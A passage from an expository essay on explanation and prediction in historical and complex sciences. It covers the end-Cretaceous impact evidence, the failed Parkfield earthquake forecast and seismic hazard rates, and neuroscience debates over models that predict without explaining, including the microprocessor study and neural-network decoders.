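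Scriven was right that evolutionary biologists can make progress without forecasting how species will evolve. But explaining something that has already happened isn't enough for progress. Barash's explanation taught people little about bluebirds because he didn't test it against the obvious alternative. Nobody forecast that one of Lenski's populations would start to use citrate around generation 31,000. Biologists made progress in understanding this change by working out what else should happen if their explanation was right, then reviving old samples and moving the DNA to check.

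## Geology: establishing causes and preparing for earthquakes without dates

Geologists can't rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs the way Lenski could thaw old bacteria and let them evolve again. Turner (2013) points out in *Historical geology* that nobody can manipulate the past, although physicists can manipulate particles too small to see. Geologists have still found convincing causes for events that happened many millions of years ago. Earthquakes are easier to explain than to forecast, so engineers have had to find ways to prepare for them without knowing when they will happen.

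### Looking for a smoking gun

An experimenter testing whether iron expands when heated can heat one bar after another and keep everything else the same. Cleland contrasts this with historical research, which is usually about a single event that nobody can repeat.

On Cleland's account, historical research starts when scientists find puzzling traces. They think of several hypotheses that could explain the traces, then look for a smoking gun, which is a newly found trace that shows that one hypothesis explains the total evidence better than its rivals. This may take several rounds, because a new trace may count against only some of the rivals, and someone may think of another hypothesis. The search can also fail if no one has thought of the right hypothesis, or if the trace that would reveal it is too faint for existing instruments to detect.

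Cleland's main example is the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago, which killed 75–85% of all species, including the dinosaurs. Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanic eruptions and a meteorite. The evidence didn't strongly favour any of them, and most suspected that nobody would ever know the cause.

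A thin layer of clay between two layers of limestone marks the end of the Cretaceous in rocks around the world. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long this clay had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium content. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust, but dust from space adds a little at a steady rate, so the amount in the clay should show how long it took to form. The clay contained about 30 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side, more than Luis could explain by any known geological process. Researchers later found high iridium levels in the same layer around the world, including levels 1,000 times normal at some North American sites.

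Most of the Earth's iridium sank towards the centre when the planet formed. Asteroids and comets usually contain more of it than the crust does, so a large impact could have spread iridium over the whole planet. But volcanoes also bring up material from deep inside the Earth, and at about the right time there were eruptions across at least a million square kilometres of India. So the iridium favoured an impact or volcanoes over the other explanations, but didn't show which of the two was right.

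In 1984, researchers reported that the clay also contained shocked quartz, grains with sets of parallel fractures that cross one another. Fracturing quartz this way takes enormous pressure, and geologists then knew of shocked quartz only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Later fieldwork did not show that violent eruptions could produce such grains, or that volcanoes could spread so much iridium around the world. Most scientists concluded that an object 10 to 15 kilometres wide had hit the Earth.

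This didn't show that the impact had caused the extinctions. The fossil record was too imprecise to show whether species died out within a few years or one by one over as much as 500,000 years. Some fossils even suggested that the extinctions were well under way before the impact.

Peter Ward therefore studied the ammonites, sea animals that often had coiled shells. If the impact had killed them, their fossils should continue right up to the clay and then stop. On the Spanish coast of the Bay of Biscay, the closest ammonite he found was 10 metres below the clay, so he suspected that ammonites had died out thousands of years before the impact. He then moved a short way up the coast to France and found plenty of ammonites right up to the clay. The ones in Spain had apparently suffered a local crisis.

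Plant fossils also suggested a sudden catastrophe. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant up to the bottom of the clay and then disappears, and fern spores are abundant above the clay. Ferns are among the first plants to move into devastated land, as botanists saw after Mount St Helens erupted. Any one of these findings could be misleading, but it would be a strange coincidence if the iridium, the quartz, the ammonites and the pollen were all misleading at the same level in the rock. Researchers who study AI models look for similar agreement between different kinds of evidence.

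Geologists later identified a crater of the right age, about 200 kilometres across, on the coast of Mexico. Cleland argues that the discovery mattered less than people often think, because most geologists already accepted the impact and wouldn't have been surprised if nobody had found a crater. About 70% of Earth's surface is ocean, and the movement of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed a crater there.

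### Why one event leaves so many clues

Cleland argues that scientists can expect to find a smoking gun because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. A single event usually has many different effects, and a few of them are enough to infer that it happened. An explosive volcanic eruption leaves ash, broken rock, hardened lava and a large crater. Geologists could infer the eruption from many different small parts of this evidence. This is how they know about a huge eruption at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago.

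Inferring the future is much harder than inferring the past. Rising magma is only one of the conditions for an eruption, and volcanologists don't fully understand the others. They also have no ash to study from an eruption that hasn't happened yet, such as the next one at Vesuvius. Cleland thinks this difference between past and future has a basis in physics. Waves spread outwards from their source, and the debris a volcano scatters never returns to it by the reverse process.

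The asymmetry also supports looking for a common cause when traces occur together in a way that seems unlikely. Elliott Sober objects that such matches often have separate causes, as with bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice, which have both risen for two centuries. Cleland replies that this match is not unlikely, because two quantities that each have an even chance of rising or falling steadily will move in the same direction half the time. Chance is a far less plausible explanation for iridium and shocked quartz occurring in the same thin layer all over the world.

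Scientists sometimes have to abandon the idea that their evidence has a common cause. Palaeontologists long thought that one drawn-out mass extinction occurred at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago. Better fossils and dates showed that there had been two, about 10 million years apart, so palaeontologists began looking for a cause of each.

A more serious limit is that traces decay. Turner has argued that natural processes destroy so much information about the past that the asymmetry doesn't justify much optimism. He said, for example, that palaeontologists would never discover the colours of dinosaurs. But in 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues identified grains of pigment in a fossil bird feather, and by 2010 two teams had used such grains to work out the colour patterns of two small feathered dinosaurs.

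This is a good reason not to declare a question about the past unanswerable, but the asymmetry doesn't guarantee that we can answer any particular question. An event may leave many traces that don't distinguish between the hypotheses scientists care about, as the iridium didn't clearly distinguish between an impact and volcanoes. If the quartz had weathered away, geologists might still be arguing about which it was.

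### Did Ward make a prediction?

Cleland says that historical scientists accept or reject a hypothesis mainly by how well it explains the evidence, and less by its predictions. The Alvarezes weren't looking for a layer rich in iridium when they found one. Even today, nobody could deduce such a layer from the impact, because the object might have contained little iridium, or geological processes might have scattered it. Ward described his ammonite work as testing a prediction, but Cleland considers that prediction very vague, since it was only that rocks somewhere on Earth probably had ammonites just below the clay and none above it.

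Turner thinks this definition of prediction is too narrow. A hypothesis can make some evidence more probable without implying it. On the standard he proposes, evidence $E$ supports hypothesis $H_1$ over hypothesis $H_2$ if

$$P(E \mid H_1) > P(E \mid H_2)$$

As with *Tiktaalik*, finding something can then count for much more than finding nothing. If the chance of finding a worldwide iridium layer was 30% after extinctions caused by an impact and 1% after extinctions caused by a disease, finding one would favour the impact by 30 to 1, but finding none would favour the disease by only about 1.4 to 1. This could explain why, as Cleland reports, scientists still took seriously the idea that an impact caused the Permian extinctions, although they hadn't found an iridium layer from that time.

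By this standard, Ward's claim about ammonites was a novel prediction. Nobody could have designed the impact hypothesis to fit the French fossils, because nobody knew about them. Cleland replies that the fossils would have been just as significant if Ward had found them by accident. That seems right, but even then the hypothesis wouldn't have been designed to fit them. Cleland and Turner agree that the fossils were good evidence, so this part of their dispute is mostly about the word "prediction".

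They disagree more about failed predictions. Turner's example is snowball Earth, the hypothesis that ice covered the whole planet several times between about 850 and 555 million years ago. Ice reflects sunlight, so spreading ice cools the planet, which makes the ice spread further. Some geologists inferred that a complete freeze would have shut down the water cycle, so that no new sediment formed for a long time. In 2002, Leather and colleagues tested this in Oman and found layers of sediment among the glacial debris, which had formed over a fairly short time. In earlier work, Turner presented this as a rare case where scientists rejected a historical hypothesis because a prediction failed.

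Cleland replies that they didn't reject it. They had never agreed on whether the ice cover was complete, how thick it was or how long it lasted. The claim about sediment came from climate models with many uncertain assumptions, and later geological processes can mix up the layers at a single site. Some researchers now think the water cycle weakened but didn't stop.

Cleland seems to be right about what happened, but the rocks in Oman count against the harshest version of the hypothesis. In 2000, two years before the results from Oman, Hyde and colleagues had already published a climate simulation in which a belt of open water survived near the equator, so this milder version was not invented just to save the hypothesis from those results.

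The Alvarezes' work provides a better example for Turner. A supernova close enough to spread iridium over the Earth should also have left plutonium-244, which decays slowly enough for some of it to survive. The Alvarezes looked for it in the clay, found none, and rejected the supernova hypothesis. Cleland could say that an impact explained the total evidence better, but part of that evidence was the absence of the plutonium they had expected from a supernova.

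Jeffares (2008), in *Testing times*, raises the different objection that reasoning about the past relies on regularities that scientists can test in the present. For example, archaeologists compare the marks dogs leave when they gnaw bones with the marks people leave when they butcher animals with primitive tools. Cleland replies that such regularities are only tools for interpreting traces. They are also much weaker than the laws the covering-law model requires, because too many things can happen to a bone over millions of years.

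The shocked quartz example suggests that these tools matter a great deal. The quartz was evidence of an impact only because volcanoes don't seem to fracture quartz in this way, and geologists can check that general claim at volcanoes today.

Turner also points out that some historical research doesn't look for a smoking gun. For example, animals tend to be smaller after mass extinctions than before. No single fossil could establish this, because it is a pattern across a huge number of fossils.

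### Earthquakes without dates

The Earth's outer shell is made of plates that move a few centimetres a year. In California, the Pacific plate slides past the North American plate along the San Andreas fault. Deep underground this movement is steady, but nearer the surface friction holds parts of the fault in place. The rock on both sides bends until the fault suddenly slips, causing an earthquake.

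Geologists have tested this theory without forecasting earthquakes. In the early 1960s, Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, combined the idea that new sea floor forms from lava at ocean ridges and then moves outwards with the idea that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Lava records the direction of the field as it cools, so there should be magnetic stripes along each ridge, with the same pattern on both sides. If the sea floor moves outwards at 3 centimetres a year, and the last reversal was 780,000 years ago, the first stripe should end about 23 kilometres from the ridge. By 1966, ship surveys had found matching stripes.

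In *Prediction and Testing in Historical Natural Science*, Rossetter (2025) uses this case to argue that historical and experimental scientists may work in more similar ways than some philosophers think. He also discusses James Hutton, who expected that if granite had once been molten, veins of it would run into the surrounding rock. Hutton found such veins in Scotland in 1785.

Plate tectonics also led to a successful prediction about earthquakes. In some places a fracture cuts across an ocean ridge and the two halves of the ridge don't line up, as if the sea floor had slid along the fracture and carried them apart. In 1965, J. Tuzo Wilson argued that if new sea floor is spreading from both halves, the two sides of the fracture between them must be sliding in the opposite direction to the one the offset suggests. Lynn Sykes confirmed this from earthquake records two years later.

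So the theory predicts where most earthquakes will happen and which way the ground will move, but not when. Friction and stress vary along a fault, and seismologists can't measure them in enough detail several kilometres underground. In 2026, Science Focus reported in *Chance of mega earthquake hitting California now at a 'historic high'* that two big faults in southern California were under more stress than at any time in the past 1,000 years. The study behind the article didn't predict when either fault would slip.

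### The Parkfield forecast

Seismologists did once try to predict the date of an earthquake. They chose Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault, because it had had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 at fairly regular intervals. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) attributed this regularity to a "stuck patch" of the fault about 25 kilometres long. They assumed that plate movement loaded the patch at 2.8 centimetres a year and that each earthquake released 60 centimetres of slip. The next earthquake would therefore take about 21 years ($60/2.8$) to build up.

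To estimate the date, they fitted a straight line to the years of the past earthquakes:

$$T = 21.7\,n + 1836.2$$

where $T$ is the year of earthquake number $n$.

| Earthquake | Year on the line | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1858 | 1857 |
| 2 | 1880 | 1881 |
| 3 | 1901 | 1901 |
| 4 | 1923 | 1922 |
| 5 | 1945 | 1934 (left out of the fit) |
| 6 | 1966 | 1966 |
| 7 | 1988 | 2004 |

Bakun and Lindh estimated a 95% chance that the seventh earthquake would come before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the US government's National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council had approved. Scientists filled the area with instruments, including a laser system that could detect a change of about a millimetre over several kilometres. They issued their highest alert in October 1992 and November 1993, but no magnitude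 6 earthquake followed.

The Parkfield earthquake finally came on 28 September 2004. The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), in *Comparison with the forecast*, notes that it had about the right magnitude and broke the expected part of the fault. But the fault broke from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction from the previous three earthquakes. A magnitude 5 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the main earthquake in both 1934 and 1966, but there was no foreshock in 2004. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious warning signs either, although the dense network of instruments was working. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible.

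The weakest part of the forecast was its treatment of the 1934 earthquake. Bakun and Lindh left it out because they thought a smaller earthquake 55 hours earlier had set it off early. Their model allowed for an early earthquake but not a late one, since the fault had to slip once the stress reached its limit. Their explanation could be correct, but it has the same limitation as Scriven's example of paresis, because a similar small earthquake in almost the same place in 1975 didn't set off a large one.

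Savage (1993) argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* that Bakun and Lindh had dropped the 1934 earthquake because it didn't fit, and had ignored simpler explanations that included it. He thought those explanations would be better even if the predicted earthquake came soon. He also pointed out that everyone already knew in 1985 that the predicted earthquake hadn't happened yet, so the 95% deadline should have been October 1991.

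Bakun and Lindh's model gave a 95% probability of an earthquake at Parkfield between 1985 and 1993. If earthquakes there came at random, once every 22 years on average, the probability of at least one in that period would still have been about 30%, so a successful forecast would have favoured the model over pure chance by only about 3 to 1. The forecast failed, which favoured chance by about 14 to 1, because failure had a probability of 5% under the model and about 70% under chance. The forecast was useful as a test partly because it was so confident.

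The US Geological Survey (USGS) calls the prediction unusually precise about the place, time and magnitude. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, call it too vague in several important ways, and say that an earthquake like the one in 2004 was to be expected even under a simple model without a regular cycle. Sources also differ on the magnitude that was forecast. CISN gives it as about 6, while *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* gives it as 5.5 to 6. Nobody disputes that the deadline passed without the predicted earthquake.

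Parkfield now looks fairly ordinary. On CISN's scale of earthquake irregularity, where 0 means perfectly regular, most sequences score between 0.3 and 0.7, and Parkfield scores 0.44. By current models, the 2004 earthquake wasn't late. *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) describes the USGS's preparations for the next one. Past intervals have ranged from 12 to 38 years, so going by these alone, it could have come as early as 2016 and might not come until 2042.

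### Building for a rate

After the 2004 earthquake, Bakun and colleagues recommended improving predictions of how strongly the ground will shake and where. Engineers need this information to design buildings, and it doesn't include the date of an earthquake.

Hazard maps show how often each place should expect shaking of a given strength. To calculate this, seismologists first estimate how often each nearby fault produces earthquakes, partly by digging trenches across faults to find and date old ruptures. EarthScope, a research organisation that runs earthquake monitoring networks, reports that the major faults in southern California tend to break every 100 to 300 years, but not on a schedule. Seismologists then estimate how likely each earthquake is to shake the site that hard. If fault $i$ produces $r_i$ earthquakes a year, each with a chance $p_i$ of strong enough shaking, the yearly rate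 at the site is

$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i\, p_i$$

Suppose one fault has a large earthquake every 200 years on average, and each has a 30% chance of shaking a school above a given strength. Another fault has a smaller earthquake every 50 years on average, each with a 3% chance of shaking the school that strongly. Together, they produce such shaking at the school at a rate of $0.3/200 + 0.03/50 = 0.0021$ times a year, or about once every 475 years on average.

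To find the chance of such shaking while the school is in use, we can start with the chance that it doesn't happen. In any one year this is about $1 - 1/475$. If the years are independent, the chance of escaping it for 50 years is $(1 - 1/475)^{50}$, which is very close to $e^{-50/475}$, or 90%. So the chance of at least one such event is

$$1 - e^{-50/475} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%. The same formula, with 8 years and an average of 22, gives the 30% for Parkfield. It also shows that "once every 475 years" doesn't mean that people are safe for the next 475 years or that the shaking is certain to come by then. The chance of at least one event in 475 years is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%.

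The formula assumes that an earthquake is equally likely every year, however long ago the last one was. This is doubtful for a single fault, because stress takes time to build up. Some official forecasts for California account for the time since the last earthquake.

Building codes use these rates to set design requirements. The European code has long recommended designing ordinary buildings not to collapse in shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Codes in the United States have used stronger, rarer shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once every 2,475 years on average.

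A rate is enough for this decision because a stronger building gives protection whenever the earthquake comes. Suppose the school costs $10 million, and spending another $200,000 would cut its chance of collapsing in strong shaking from 50% to 5%. With a 10% chance of such shaking, the extra strength prevents an average loss of $0.10 \times 0.45 \times 10$ million, or $450,000, which exceeds its cost even without counting the lives it may save. The rate doesn't help in deciding whether to evacuate the school tomorrow, because the chance of strong shaking on any given day is only about 1 in 170,000, so that decision would need a forecast like the one that failed at Parkfield.

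Engineers also need to know which changes to a building would keep it standing in an earthquake. They can test these interventional predictions by shaking model buildings on a platform, so they can learn how a stronger frame changes the outcome without knowing when the next earthquake will happen.

Rates can be wrong too. Testing one at a single school could take thousands of years, but scientists can combine results from many places. If a map gives each of 1,000 sites a 10% chance of such shaking within 50 years, about 100 of them should have it in that time. If 200 did, and the sites were far enough apart to be independent, the map would almost certainly be wrong. In practice, one earthquake shakes many neighbouring sites, so a real test needs more sites or more time.

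Some models used to estimate earthquake rates have already done badly. Jackson and Kagan report that the characteristic earthquake model, in which a section of a fault repeatedly produces much the same earthquake, failed comprehensive tests in its original form. Official hazard calculations used modified versions with more adjustable parameters. Jackson and Kagan warn that the extra parameters make these versions harder to refute. They also add the risk of overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober described. Errors in the estimated rate matter to the people in the school. If strong shaking came every 100 years on average rather than every 475, the chance of it in 50 years would be about 39% instead of 10%.

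## Neuroscience: when explanation and prediction come apart

Neuroscientists can explain the course of a single nerve impulse, and they can predict it far better than seismologists can predict an earthquake. For larger parts of the brain, the most predictive models are often ones that nobody understands very well.

### The nerve impulse

The inside of a resting nerve cell has a lower voltage than the outside. If the inside voltage rises far enough, sodium ions rush in and raise it further. Potassium ions then flow out and lower it again, all within a few thousandths of a second.

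In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this process with equations based on experiments on a giant nerve fibre from a squid. The main one is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

where $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, $C$ is how much charge the membrane stores per volt, and $I$ is any current the experimenter puts in. The other terms are the flows of sodium, of potassium and of a small leak. For each flow, $g$ is how easily the ions can pass at most, and $E$ is the voltage at which the flow stops. The quantities $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the voltage. A rise in voltage quickly opens the way for sodium ($m$), then more slowly closes it ($h$) and opens the way for potassium ($n$). Because $m$ is cubed, sodium barely flows at first and then surges. When $m$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $m^3$ rises from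 0.001 to 0.73.

Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how $m$, $h$ and $n$ behave by holding the voltage fixed and measuring the current. They then calculated what would happen if the voltage could change freely. The equations gave an impulse of the right shape, travelling along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. They already knew what an impulse looked like, but they had fitted their equations to the fixed-voltage measurements, so the impulse was use-novel evidence. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, treats this as a model case because the same few variables both predict and explain the impulse.

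The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe how the membrane lets ions through at each voltage, but they don't show which parts of the membrane do this or how. Hodgkin and Huxley had pictured charged particles moving inside the membrane, though they warned that the equations' success was not evidence for this picture, because quite different equations could have fitted the measurements equally well. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through a single channel in a membrane in 1976, and Roderick MacKinnon's group worked out the structure of a potassium channel in 1998. So for decades, neuroscientists had a good explanation of the impulse but not of the currents behind it.

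The equations also can't predict when a cell in a living brain will fire unless someone knows what signals it is receiving from what may be thousands of other cells. Many neuroscientists have therefore hoped to learn more by recording from far more cells at once.

### Three games and 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on a device that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. It was used in the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced how its 3,510 main transistors connect. Because a transistor is a tiny switch with simple, well-known behaviour, this wiring diagram was enough to simulate the whole chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

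Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviour. They simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, and could see the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

One of their methods was to damage the chip, as neuroscientists study injured brains. They forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Forcing on any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which one game happened to need in its first moments and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who didn't know how the chip works might wrongly conclude that some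 of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

The other methods had similar problems:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | All are physically of one type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
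| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Weak ones between pairs, strong ones across the group | The parts interact in very simple ways |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, one is false, and one real influence is missing |
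| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

Many of these results look like published findings about brains. They are very different from what electrical engineering students learn about how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and might then send two numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone who knows this can work out what the chip will do with a program it has never run.

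The damage experiments don't allow this. They give true predictions about interventions, because the chip is deterministic and forcing the same transistor on will always stop the same game. But they don't show which of the other transistors a fourth game would need. In Dellsén's terms, they give a dependency model that is accurate but far from comprehensive.

The simulation predicts everything the chip does, but a person who can run it still may not know that the chip contains an adder.

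### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording admit that brains are different from chips. Evolution produced the brain, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Neurons are noisy, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But some differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor and an experimenter can alter any part of it.

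Michael Lewicki, a neural processing expert quoted in Communications of the ACM, objected that one group's failure doesn't show that a whole field will fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. This is a fair point against the most pessimistic reading of the experiment, but Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists wouldn't understand the chip with their current approaches.

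In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object to what the experiment counted as behaviour. Ten seconds of a game without a player is only a fragment, and Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then look for the parts of the chip responsible. Krakauer and colleagues think that even a complete recording of a real game would help little without such a hypothesis.

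Sound localisation in barn owls is a good example of a theory that came before the neural recordings. A sound from an owl's left reaches its left ear slightly before its right. If the ears are 5 centimetres apart, the difference is at most about 0.15 milliseconds. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve fibres delay the signals from the ears by various amounts, and that certain cells fire only when signals from both ears arrive together. The cell that fires would then show where the sound came from. Researchers later found such delays and such cells in barn owls. Gerbils, however, locate sounds in a different way, so even a theory that describes a workable mechanism has to be tested on each species.

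Jonas and Kording largely agree about the need for theories. They say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study lacked a theory of which structures do what, rather than data. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that standard methods can produce tidy patterns that mean very little, but much weaker evidence about what those methods can do when someone is testing a specific hypothesis. It also showed the value of testing a method where the answer is known, which researchers now do with AI models as well.

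### Reading a movement from the brain

Some neuroscientists have a practical reason to care more about prediction. They implant electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to. A program called a decoder must predict the intended movement from the activity of the neurons.

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that decoders have become better at predicting while giving scientists less understanding of the brain. An early method, from 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The decoder adds up these directions, giving more weight to the neurons that fire more:

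$$\text{movement} = \sum_i r_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the preferred direction of neuron $i$ and $r_i$ is how strongly it fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires twice as strongly as one that prefers "left", the cursor should move down and somewhat to the left, at about 27 degrees from straight down. Anyone can see roughly what will happen without a computer. However, the method wrongly assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread.

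In 2006, researchers improved on this with a decoder that also uses the path of the movement so far to smooth out noise. In 2012, David Sussillo and colleagues trained a neural network as a decoder, and users reached their targets faster with it. But the network was built without explicit assumptions about what the neurons represent, and its builders can't describe in words how a change in firing affects the movement.

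Chirimuuta finds the same trend in research on vision. Early models assumed that certain cells add the light from some parts of an image and subtract the light from others. These models predict responses to simple dots and bars fairly well, but they fail on photographs and films of natural scenes. By 2016, a neural network trained on the responses of cells in the retina to random flickering dots could also predict their responses to natural scenes fairly well.

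Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off arises because the networks predict well by approximating the complicated function that the neurons compute, and this complexity also makes the networks hard to understand. Even if someone wrote out a network's equation, it would have so many terms that nobody could see what followed from it. The network also doesn't explain why neurons compute this function and not another. She doesn't think all of science faces this trade-off, but she expects it where a system is very complex and scientists want to predict its behavior outside simplified laboratory conditions.

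Her argument uses de Regt and Dieks's idea of intelligibility. By Dellsén's standard, which also requires accuracy, the old decoders provide only limited understanding. But the networks don't do much better, because people gain no understanding from an accurate function they can't grasp.

### Can scientists understand a complex model?

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with using the model to understand the brain. They accept that a simple model is easier to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand brains, and a complex model they only partly understand may help them more.

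They imagine two people, Bob and Alice, who want to predict something that depends on five factors. Bob uses only two of them and simply adds them up. Alice has an accurate formula with all five, but finds it hard to use and always leaves out the last one. Suppose the correct answer is

$$0.8x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4 + 0.1x_5$$

and every factor equals 10. The correct answer is then 27. Bob, who understands his model perfectly, says 20. Alice says 26.

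The example shows that perfect understanding of a bad model can be worth less than partial understanding of a good one. But Alice can read most of her formula, and the builders of Sussillo's decoder had nothing like it. The example therefore helps only if researchers can extract such a formula from a trained network.

Crook and Kästner think they sometimes can. Chris Olah's group studied how an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 detects curves. This part of the network has more than 50,000 adjustable numbers, but the group found that they carry out a procedure simple enough to describe in a few sentences. The group then rebuilt this part by hand. In 2023, Konstantin Willeke and colleagues found that neurons in a visual area of the monkey brain respond to features like eyes, fur and curves, much as some units in InceptionV1 do. They suggested using the network to predict how groups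 of these neurons respond to borders between colours, then testing the predictions on monkeys.

This is a sensible way to get hypotheses about the brain, and it answers the claim that complex models can never help. It doesn't show that the approach will work for the decoders Chirimuuta discusses. Detecting curves may be one of the simpler things a network does, and Crook and Kästner themselves say it is an empirical question whether complex models deepen understanding.

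In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson adds that a model that seems unintelligible today may become intelligible as scientists develop new concepts and tools. Chirimuuta answers that simple models will always be easier to understand. That is probably true, but it matters less if scientists eventually understand the complex models well enough.

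### Two fields change places

According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, neuroscience has been moving towards prediction and AI research towards explanation. Neuroscientists now use a public leaderboard, Brain-Score, to rank models by how well they predict brain recordings. Interpretability researchers look for circuits in neural networks, often by switching parts off, a method neuroscientists have long used on brains.

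The essay warns neuroscientists that prediction can't replace explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels, but it can also cause headaches. A program might learn to predict from a patient's headaches that the Parkinson's symptoms will improve. If the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches go away and the prediction fails, although L-DOPA works as well as before. A causal explanation has to identify relations that still hold when someone intervenes.

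Interpretability researchers have also run into problems that should worry neuroscientists. Switching off a set of neurons can make them appear to perform a function that depends on other parts. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with its size. A system with 20 parts has about a million possible combinations of parts to switch off. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time. Testing every pair would have taken about 6 million more experiments per game. Researchers can avoid most of this work if they have a good hypothesis about which parts to test.

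The essay on AI and understanding, also in The Transmitter, describes a case of prediction without explanation. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to give the force of gravity on the planets, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. According to the essay, nobody could use such a model to send a rocket to the moon. The result shows that accurate forecasts are poor evidence that a model has found a physical law, though a study of one model trained on one kind of data doesn't show that AI models can't discover such laws.

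The same essay discusses whether the public would mind. The United States spends more than $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment, presumably because people expect science to be useful. If a program that nobody understands could prevent seizures, most patients would be glad to have it. But doctors would also want to know whether it would keep working for a patient who started a new drug, and they can't judge that from past accuracy if the drug changes what the program relies on.

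### Two wiring diagrams

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Three decades later, Krakauer and colleagues still called scientists' understanding of how this wiring produces the worm's behaviour "frustratingly incomplete".

The diagram has helped answer specific questions. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to work out which neurons make the worm back away from a touch, and checked their account by killing neurons with a laser. But the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, or in many cases whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also leaves out chemical signals that travel between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Activity often didn't spread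 as models based on the wiring predicted, partly because of these chemical signals.

The fruit fly's brain is about 400 times as large. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 of its neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron keeps a running total of the signals it receives, which gradually decays, and fires if the total gets high enough. The team used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They took the remaining settings from earlier research, except for one adjustable number, the strength of one connection.

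They then asked which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The simulation predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make a particular motor neuron fire. To check, the team bred flies in which light switches on one type of neuron at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved:

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
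| Simulation predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. The simulation's positive predictions are more impressive. Of the 11 types it predicted would move the proboscis, 10 did, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that do. It missed 4 of the 14 types that move the proboscis.

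The detailed wiring mattered a lot. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run out of 100.

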